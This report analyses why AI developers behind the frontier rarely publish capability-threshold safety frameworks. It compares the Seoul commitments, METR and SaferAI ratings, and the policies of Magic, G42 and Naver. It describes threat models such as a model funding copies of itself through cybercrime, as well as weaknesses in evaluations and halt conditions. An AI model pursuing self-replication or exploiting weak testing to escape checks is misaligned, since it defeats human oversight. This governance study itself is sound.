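# Why AI developers outside the frontier rarely adopt capability-threshold safety frameworks

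## What capability-threshold frameworks are and which developers have published one

Since 2023, some developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, have published policies that link a model's abilities to the company's own conduct. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, the company must add specified safeguards before it goes further, or stop. Such a policy is called a capability-threshold framework or an if-then framework. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first example in September 2023. Twelve companies had a policy of this kind, or something close to it, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them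 in December 2025.

Most AI developers have no capability-threshold framework or anything similar. In Japan, India and Russia, companies that train language models have mostly published statements of ethical principle, internal governance policies or rules for running a service safely. The possible explanations lead to different expectations about what these companies will do as their models improve. A company that has no framework because its models are weak can be expected to write one when they become more capable, but a company whose managers regard bioweapon scenarios as science fiction probably won't.

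### From a test result to a consequence

A full framework has a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, safeguards and a halt condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has all five, and its biological threshold, which METR quotes from version 2, is clear enough to follow through each of them.

The threat model is a plausible path from the model to severe harm. Here, a person with basic technical training but no experience of weapons work uses the model to make a known biological or chemical agent. The capability threshold, which OpenAI labels High, is the point at which the model gives such a person "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the person could have managed anyway. OpenAI sets that baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which include textbooks and search engines of that year but not AI models released since.

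Developers then test the model by comparing its answers to biology questions with those of experts, or by running uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. OpenAI's models have come closer to the threshold over time. OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats, which it rated a medium risk. It later reported that deep research, its tool for extended web research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before safeguards were added.

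A model on the cusp of High is still below the threshold, so that result alone does not trigger the duties that apply at High. If OpenAI judges that the next model has crossed the threshold, it may not deploy that model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it must protect the model with appropriate security while development continues. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI expects safeguards against misuse to resist attempts to trick the model, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted people. At the Critical level, above High, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release, and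 it promises to "halt further development" if it lacks them.

Getting from a result to a consequence still takes a good deal of judgement. "Meaningful" has no number attached to it, and Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for stating their thresholds in numbers. It is also unclear who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the internal group that advises on these decisions. Even so, the link between results and consequences is in writing, so a company that doesn't follow it has broken a specific commitment.

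A company whose only published document is a set of ethics principles could get the same test result. Such principles state values, such as that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and under human control, but they contain no measured trigger and no fixed consequence. Someone at the company might well decide that helping a novice towards a pathogen is incompatible with "safe" and hold up the release. But the principles do not oblige the company to run the test at all, or to do anything in particular once it has the result. It could release the model unchanged, release it with a warning, or cancel it, and defend any of these choices as consistent with what it had published.

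Ethics principles cover matters that most capability-threshold frameworks leave out, such as a recruitment tool that marks down women, and a company could reasonably want both. A framework is not itself law, although the European Union and California have begun to write such documents into legislation. Unlike a general promise to develop AI responsibly, a framework makes commitments specific enough for outsiders to tell when the company breaks them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues could point to both the promise and the breach. They also report that xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final version, published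 a month after the model, no longer included specific thresholds.

### The Seoul commitments

The main push for companies to write frameworks came from Britain and South Korea, which announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai) from China.

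Under the voluntary commitments, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the framework was to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It was also to explain how the company had arrived at those thresholds and describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds. They also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open about how they carried it out.

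The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, they place no obligations on a signatory for its best model if that model trails the leaders. A company may also define its thresholds by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting instead of by capabilities, so a signatory can meet the commitments with a document that contains no capability threshold.

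Four more companies signed the commitments on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit. They were the American companies NVIDIA and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists that date as its latest update, so the total stands at twenty.

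None of the twenty companies is Japanese, Indian or Russian, although Japan's government backed the project at the summit. Japan was among the countries whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the day of the company announcement, while India and Russia were not, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

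### Who published

Signing was a poor predictor of whether a developer would publish a framework. The table combines METR's analysis of the twelve policies with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of signatories, both as of December 2025.

| What the signatory had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety policy with capability thresholds (9) | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
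| A safety policy without capability thresholds (3) | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Another kind of document (2) | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

All twelve companies with a policy are signatories, and all three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

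The top two rows of the table are less distinct than they look. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Naver's policy and conditions for halting development in NVIDIA's, so a company can commit to stopping without naming a capability that would make it stop. A stricter classification could move xAI down from the top row, because its final framework dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a release decision.

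The evidence for 2026 is less complete. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Mistral had still published no framework two years after signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have an unpublished one. For 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's list of December 2025 appears to be the latest public check, so their position in late 2026 is uncertain. Twelve publishers is therefore the best available count, though it may be slightly out of date.

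The frameworks have changed more than the list of developers that have published one. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR now lists version 3.4. The new policy turned some of the company's unconditional promises, including one to consider a pause, into recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Any explanation of why a company in Tokyo or Bengaluru has not copied the leaders should account for the leaders' own loosening of the halt condition, the most burdensome of the five parts.

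### How much the documents commit a company to

Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They marked each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm promises more than phrases like "may consider". One researcher marked the first three headings and another the fourth, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

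The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%, the lowest. A company that combined the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

G42 is well behind the frontier but ranks above Google. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so the ranking is weaker evidence that such a developer can write a stronger document than Google can. The marks also depend heavily on what a rater counts. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looks at more than the frameworks and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study measures whether a commitment exists on paper, so a company could earn marks for a threshold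 set far too high to catch anything, or for a promise it never keeps. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

The score doesn't show which companies have adopted capability thresholds, because it measures the breadth of a company's written risk management. Magic has thresholds and Naver does not, but their scores are one point apart. NVIDIA has none, yet it ties with xAI at 16%. METR's simpler classification, based on whether a policy names dangerous capabilities that trigger a response, separates companies with thresholds from the rest.

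### Six explanations and what they predict

There are six competing explanations for why AI developers outside the frontier rarely adopt capability-threshold frameworks. Each implies a prediction about which developers will publish one and what should persuade a company to change its mind.

| Explanation | Should publish | Should not publish | What would change a company's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
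| Distance from the frontier: "our models are too weak to be dangerous" | Developers at or near the frontier | Developers well behind it at the same date | A model of its own that comes near a threshold |
| Application and enterprise focus: "we sell tools for set tasks to businesses" | Companies that offer general-purpose models to anyone | Companies with business customers, even if their models are strong | A general public release, or customers who demand a framework |
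| Soft-law culture: "we follow our government's guidance" | Companies whose government recommends capability thresholds | Companies whose government recommends ethics principles | New guidance, or a law |
| Foreign base models: "somebody else trained it" | Developers that train from scratch | Developers that adapt another company's model | A switch to training from scratch, or proof that its own further training adds dangerous abilities |
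| Doubt that the thresholds apply: "these scenarios are speculative" | Companies whose leaders take the scenarios seriously | Sceptics, however capable their models | A real incident, or measured uplift from its own model |
| Never having been asked: "nobody invited us" | Companies that a government or safety group approached | Companies that nobody approached | An invitation |

Being behind the frontier is a stronger reason not to adopt a framework under some threshold wordings than others. OpenAI measures risk against the tools available in 2021, so a developer two years behind the leaders will still cross its thresholds, only later. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a trailing developer's model can hardly do when a stronger one is already on sale. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under which Anthropic might lower its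 safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Both rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond the tools people already have. A company that accepts this reasoning can stay behind the frontier indefinitely without having to add safeguards.

Developers that build on foreign base models can make a similar argument. A developer that further trains an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, can reply that wrongdoers already have access to the original. It can also assume that the original developer did the testing, but that assumption is weaker when the base model comes from Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, because neither company has published an if-then promise.

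A company may have no capability-threshold framework because it believes its models are still below the thresholds, or because it doubts that the thresholds matter. A positive test result would remove the first reason, but a company with the second would dispute that the test measures anything worth acting on. Cohere leaves autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework, saying that the research on such risks is immature, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders regularly play down frontier risk. A more capable model would not by itself change either company's position.

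Soft law, meaning government guidance and voluntary codes that carry no penalty, can't be the full explanation in its simple form. The Seoul commitments are themselves soft law, and Anthropic wrote its policy with no government behind it. The explanation works only in a narrower version, in which companies follow their own government's voluntary codes and pay less attention to those of other governments. If that is right, companies from the same country should publish similar documents whatever their size, business or technical rank. If enterprise focus is the explanation, firms with similar customers should instead resemble each other across borders. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell to businesses on an enormous scale, both have capability thresholds, but they are a poor test because they also build frontier models.

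The invitation hypothesis has the most striking correlation in its favour, since every publisher on METR's list has signed the Seoul commitments, ten of them at the summit and the other two, NVIDIA and Magic, in February 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, before anyone asked them at a summit, and eight of the twenty signatories still had no safety framework for severe risks by December 2025. The UK government described the sixteen companies that signed at the summit as the world's most significant AI companies, so those invited also tended to be close to the frontier. The announcement doesn't list companies that declined, so the absence of Japanese or Indian companies could mean that they refused or that they were not invited. METR has since published a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers and offers help to frontier labs that want to write a policy, so the lack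 of a template is a weaker excuse than it was in 2024.

Most companies outside the frontier fit several rows of the table. A Japanese firm that adapts an American open-weight model for corporate clients, follows its ministry's guidance and received no invitation fits at least five, so its lack of a framework doesn't support one explanation over another. The useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes, starting with developers that wrote thresholds even though they were behind the frontier.

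## Magic and G42: thresholds written by developers behind the frontier

A company whose models trail the leaders can publish the test result at which it would begin to worry and what it would do then, even if it can fairly argue that it has no dangerous capability to control. Magic, an American start-up that builds AI models for programming, and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, both did this. METR counts them among the companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, and that promised intensive testing only once their models came close.

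### Magic

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, named for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), covers four threat models, some more concrete than those of much larger companies. In cyberoffence, Magic would worry if its model gave a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, or cut a malicious expert's cost of finding new software flaws by a factor of ten. In AI research, the concern is a model that could replace high-level machine learning researchers. In autonomous replication, the concern is that a model with access to its own trained parameters could make money from cybercrime and spend it on copies of itself. Magic lists biological weapons only as a potential concern. The danger there is that a model could help a non-expert make a pandemic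 agent.

Magic calls these levels illustrative. In practice, it monitors a measure that is much easier to run, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems that its maintainers keep refreshing. If a Magic model finishes training with more than 50% accuracy, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. If a model later crosses a "red-line" in any of the four areas, Magic must take safety measures, which in the worst case include a pause.

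So most of Magic's framework is a promise to write one later. The trigger was also fairly high when Magic chose it. METR reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest programming models of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on problems from April to June of that year. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ, but it suggests that Magic put off the expensive work until it had a model about as good as the best then on sale.

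A start-up can manage the administration Magic's policy requires. Magic's engineers run the benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers, so an obvious weakness is that the people who build the model also test it. The engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes the threshold, and one employee reports the scores to the board every quarter. The board can raise the threshold, with input from outside safety advisers, if public evidence shows that models beyond it can spread freely without significant risk of catastrophe.

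Magic's purpose explains its policy better than the Seoul commitments do, because Magic signed those in February 2025 and METR was already citing the policy in August 2024. According to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger started the company in 2022 after he realised that AGI was closer than he had thought. Sequoia, an investor in Magic, describes Magic's goal as automating AI research and code generation. That is close to the capability described in Magic's own AI research threat model, so its managers could hardly dismiss the scenario as fanciful. Investor pages are marketing, but they do show how Magic wanted investors to see it. Its managers also expected to catch up. The Decoder reported that Magic had raised $465 million in total and was building supercomputers with Google Cloud and Nvidia. The managers' expectations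 for the company seem to have mattered more to the decision than its position in 2024.

There is little evidence that Magic has ever had to apply the policy. If a model had passed the threshold, Magic should have adopted a longer policy with detailed tests. METR's list of published frameworks, as of December 2025, gives update dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for Magic. Either no Magic model had passed 50% by then, or one had and Magic didn't do what it promised. An outsider can't tell which. The threshold has since become easy to pass. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model scored 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. That version uses newer problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a Magic model competitive as a programming assistant in 2026 would almost certainly pass the threshold.

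### G42

G42's framework has two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage. G42 says it may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation, although its press release presented autonomous decision-making as a risk the thresholds already covered.

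G42 starts with public and in-house benchmarks for each hazard. If its model scores lower on the relevant public tests than an outside model that testers have found definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. G42 tests in depth only when this comparison can't rule out the dangerous ability, using specialised prompting, further training and tools to avoid underestimating the model. It may also test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language, a provision that an Indian developer could copy directly.

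The presumption lets a trailing developer rely on the leaders' safety testing. That is sensible as long as the leaders publish their results and keep finding models that are clearly safe. Once they can no longer clear their strongest models, the reference point stays at the last model they cleared. A developer in G42's position then has to do its own testing when it reaches that level.

When a model crosses a threshold, G42's framework sets the response on two scales, each with four levels. The deployment scale runs from basic safeguards to protection that would withstand attempts by state programmes to trick the model. The lowest level of the security scale leaves open-source release possible, and the second requires G42 to make it highly unlikely that a malicious organisation could steal the model's parameters. If G42 can't reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict deployment,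 and if it can't reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

Decisions go to a Frontier AI Governance Board of four G42 executives: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board can investigate breaches but reports material ones to the group's executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework. When the framework was published, the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 business that houses its safety evaluation tools. G42 promises a yearly outside review, which partly makes up for the board's lack of independence.

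G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, and gave the Seoul commitments as its reason (G42, 2025). METR and SaferAI helped with the text. G42 also had a commercial interest in looking trustworthy, though it doesn't offer this as a motive. The same announcement names Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners, and a group in Abu Dhabi that relies on American suppliers has more to gain from a document in the style of the American laboratories than a company that sells only at home.

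G42 has done more than Magic to show that it has put its framework into practice. It named the board's members and launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also promised a transparency report, and G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published that October, includes a section on the framework. These steps are evidence that G42 has staff and tools for carrying out the framework. Evidence that a threshold has changed a release would be stronger, but a company whose models are still far below the thresholds may have no such case to report.

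### METR's template for pre-frontier developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* turns Magic and G42's approach into a template for other companies. In the first stage, the Pre-Frontier Measures, a company runs cheap tests and assumes that its model doesn't pose a catastrophic risk if it scores low on all of them. In the second, the Frontier Measures, the company tests directly for dangerous abilities. METR calls the draft illustrative and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

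A company remains in the low-cost stage while three conditions hold. Its models must score below a General Capability Threshold, a set of benchmark scores below which a model is considered weaker than the best models of early 2024. They must also score below the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, which use inexpensive tests of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have specially trained them on chemical or biological data, since such a model could be dangerous in biology even if it did badly at everything else.

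METR leaves the thresholds blank and supplies reference scores to help companies choose them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Used for | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | General capability | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | General capability | o1-mini 7.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, GPT-4o 39.0%, o1 42.6% |
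| MATH | Competition mathematics | General capability | Grok 2 76.1%, GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | General capability | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols | Biological and chemical hazard | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human expert 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Biological and chemical hazard | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
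| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in real software | Cyber hazard | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | AI research hazard | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

These are screening thresholds, scores below which a developer skips the more intensive tests. METR intends companies to set them conservatively, below the scores of the best models of early 2024 and well below those of human experts, so a company that copied GPT-4o's 76.6% on MATH as its limit would be more lenient than METR intended. If a model reaches any one of the thresholds, the developer has to run the more intensive tests.

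During that stage, the company tests its most advanced models during development and before each release, publishes the scores, and discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months. It also fits scaling laws, curves that relate a model's scores to the computation used to train it, to forecast how much more computation would push a future model past a threshold. It shares the forecasts with the chief executive and staff so that the switch to fuller measures doesn't surprise them. When a model crosses a threshold, a designated person notifies the chief executive, the auditor and the whole organisation, and the Frontier Measures apply immediately.

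The company then runs what METR calls the capability evaluation process. Its staff look for tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do, and try to show that their model can't do them, even with help such as further training on harmful tasks and the tools and prompts that get the best performance out of it. For biology, the company could run an uplift trial in which technical people who aren't experts attempt safe stand-in tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which abilities the evidence rules out. If they can't rule one out, the company must put the corresponding safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

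The company repeats this process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it put through. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the method counts as a fourfold increase. The company also repeats the process every six months, even if it has trained no new model, because better prompting, tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. Anthropic's version 2.2 used the same two figures to decide when a model needed a comprehensive new assessment. Neither rule applies to a company still in the cheap stage.

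Before training a much larger model, the company must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. An outside party must approve it. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop frontier development until it can.

### What screening would cost

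METR doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. For a company that already trains language models, the tests in the table should be the cheapest item, because they are public and mostly automatic. Many developers already run several of them to advertise their models, and running the whole set on a new model probably takes one engineer a few days. The company also needs someone to own the policy, a committee to approve changes, and an auditor for two to four consultations a year. I expect the auditor's fees to exceed the computing costs. The scaling laws could be difficult for a very small developer, because it needs scores from several models of different sizes to draw a curve.

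The second stage requires far more work. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the cyber tests in a model card from a company that tracks cyber risk under a responsible scaling policy. There were 100 tests for this one risk area: 58 hacking challenges across five skill areas, three simulated networks to attack, and 39 challenges from the public benchmark Cybench. Another developer's biology tests included long written questions on biological risk and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, although METR's template requires only the multiple-choice version. A company using the template would also have to secure its model against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and pay for a yearly compliance audit.

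A small developer can therefore afford a pre-frontier policy more easily while its models remain behind the frontier than once they catch up. Expense is a poor reason to publish no policy, but a finance director might well balk at a commitment whose cost will jump at an unpredictable date. Two provisions make the increase smaller. A company may sometimes argue that its model lacks a capability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of an already evaluated model, much as G42 does. It also need not run the evaluations where there is already strong reason to think the model lacks the capability.

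### A Korean model against the scores of 2024

Naver Cloud, part of the South Korean internet company Naver, released HyperCLOVA X Seed Think on 29 December 2025. It is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported that it scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. The best Korean model, from Motif Technologies, scored 45, while LG's Exaone 4.0 scored 43 and Upstage's Solar Pro2 38. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared the lead at 73.

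On that date, Naver's model was 29 points behind the frontier, which made it pre-frontier in the ordinary sense. It probably wouldn't count as pre-frontier under METR's template, because the index measures its distance from the leaders of December 2025, while the template's limits are fixed at the level of early 2024. To remain in the template's less demanding pre-frontier stage, the model would have to score below GPT-4o on MATH (76.6%) and HumanEval (91.0%), below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench (48.8%), and below all the template's other limits.

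That is unlikely for a reasoning model of its date, because reasoning training has raised scores most in mathematics and programming. Microsoft AI's model scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 97.0% on AIME 2025, a contest at least as hard as most of the problems in MATH. Microsoft ranks it among the strongest models of similar size, but not as the strongest overall. It is newer and much larger than Naver's model, so its scores can't substitute for Naver's. They do show how far developers have moved past the 2024 references, and Naver's model has to pass only one of those to leave the low-effort stage.

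Magic's and G42's rules could give different answers for the same model. Magic's trigger would depend only on LiveCodeBench, probably with the same result. Under G42's presumption, Naver could still skip the in-depth tests if its model scored below an already cleared model on the public biology and cyber benchmarks, whatever it scored in mathematics. G42's rule seems to fit a developer in this position best because it compares only the abilities that matter. METR's rule errs on the side of testing models that turn out to be harmless. A company could avoid this by raising the 2024 limits each year, but then it would be measuring its distance from the leaders again, and a model could become steadily more dangerous without ever crossing a limit.

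All three rules use benchmark scores to judge danger, but METR's own reference figures show that the scores are only a rough guide. Claude 3 Opus beat the newer and generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at finding software flaws. OpenAI built o1-mini to be good at mathematics and programming, yet it scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. A developer who looked only at SimpleQA would have taken it for a very weak model, which is a good reason to require companies to stay under every threshold.

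A model's score also depends on how the company runs the test. METR quotes a ProtocolQA score of 73.1% for o1-preview, obtained by asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, which usually does better than a single attempt. A company that tests once, in English, with no tools, can honestly report a lower score than a determined user would get. Public questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Leaked questions are the safer error here, because they lead to further testing of a harmless model, whereas weak testing misses a dangerous one. Companies do have an incentive not to understate their scores, since they use the same benchmarks to sell their models.

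### Zhipu and MiniMax

The latest checks found no framework from Zhipu (June 2026) or MiniMax (December 2025), the Chinese signatories introduced earlier. Both train their own general-purpose models, and Zhipu's GLM series is among the strongest open-weight families. If distance from the frontier were the main reason for not publishing, developers near it should have published before those well behind, and these two are the clearest exceptions.

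Both companies had been asked to adopt a framework, and by February 2025 both had an example to follow. They could have copied G42's presumption and promised in-depth testing only when comparison with a cleared model failed. Zhipu could argue that its models fall outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI. That might excuse it from testing a particular model, but it had also promised to publish a framework, and G42 published one despite having weaker models.

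Open-weight release may be part of the reason. METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the model's parameters secure. A company that gives its parameters away can't later add a filter or cut off a dangerous user. If one of its models crossed a threshold, it might have to give up open release for that model, so a threshold threatens its business more than that of a company that sells access. But Meta released open-weight models and still published thresholds, so open release makes a framework harder to adopt without ruling one out.

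## Naver: a model-risk framework replaced by a service-risk framework

Naver signed the same commitments as Zhipu and MiniMax and published its AI Safety Framework within four weeks, on 17 June 2024, eight months before the deadline. The Asia Business Daily, in *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*, described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The original framework dealt mainly with the AI models Naver trains. Version 2.0, published on 7 July 2026, deals with the services Naver runs and drops most of the provisions that resembled an if-then commitment.

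The rewrite is a useful test because much else stayed the same. Naver had the same chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and was still training its own models.

### What Naver promised in 2024

Naver (2024) named two kinds of risk in its original framework. One was loss of control, which it defined as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The other was misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons with the help of AI.

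Naver promised to evaluate AI systems regularly to guard against loss of control. It divided AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems and focused on frontier systems, the most capable ones that exist now or soon will. It aimed to evaluate these every three months, or sooner if their performance, which it estimated roughly from training computation, had risen sixfold.

It is unclear whether this rule ever covered any of Naver's own models. If "frontier" means the best in the world, the rule didn't cover them in December 2025, when Naver's new reasoning model was 29 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index. But Naver may have meant its own best models, since it also said that large language models should have periodic reviews.

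*책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* ("Corporate Efforts for Responsible AI and Implications"), a 2024 study by 장, 노 and colleagues for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, calls Naver's schedule identical to Google's and Anthropic's. It matches Google's closely, but according to the same study, Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and the sixfold figure was the safety margin between one danger level and the next.

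The bigger difference is in what happens after the test. Google looks for early signs of specified dangerous abilities and applies security and deployment measures when it finds them. Anthropic's policy was to stop training and deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready. Naver had a timetable for testing but no capability threshold. It did not say what its evaluation would measure, what result would worry it, or how it would respond.

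Its rules on misuse had clearer consequences. Naver sorted systems by whether their purpose was general or special, and by whether their need for safety guardrails was low or high:

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

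Naver's English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use, which would make the rule about authorised users absurd. The Korean original and Naver's press release refer instead to developing biochemical substances, and the press release describes a specialised tool that only qualified people may use. Naver thought a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails might exist "in theory", and it would not deploy such a system.

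This was a real condition for withholding a model, and METR counted it as one. But Naver gave no measure of when the need for guardrails becomes high, so it left the decision to its staff and board. Stelling and colleagues noted the same gap, listing missing risk indicators and risk modelling among the framework's weaknesses. They rated its governance more favourably because Naver gave a board committee a clear role.

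The Korean original of Naver (2024) expresses more doubt about the dangers than the English version. It says that loss-of-control risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could appear in very advanced systems, and that Naver would monitor it because of society's concerns. The English version says that the company takes the risk seriously and looks for "signs of alarm". The Korean text also says that misuse does not depend on how advanced a system is. A company that believes this has little reason to tie its safeguards to a level of capability, so doubt about thresholds probably shaped Naver's approach from the start.

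Naver also had a commercial reason to publish. Choi presented the framework as part of the company's plan to sell governments and businesses abroad "sovereign AI", meaning models built around a country's own language and culture.

### What version 2.0 requires

In version 2.0, Naver (2026) starts from the people a service could harm. It lists three groups to protect: users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem", which it doesn't define. It also lists three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and the prevention of unjust discrimination. Each combination of a group and a value is a category of risk, and Naver uses the nine categories to decide what to review in a particular service.

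Naver then grades the service. A service that counts as high-impact AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act belongs to a "special domain", and it gets the top grade if its impact on the protected groups is also high. For a top-grade service, Naver must carry out an impact assessment before launch and continue safety evaluations afterwards. A special-domain service with a low impact, or a general service with a broad scope, needs suitable safety measures before launch. For a general service with a narrow scope and a low impact, Naver puts some measures in place and deals with remaining problems after launch.

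Each service team applies these rules through a company-wide consultation process, CHEC 2.0, which runs from planning to evaluation after launch. The AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer, guides the teams. The board's risk management committee makes the final decisions, as it did in 2024.

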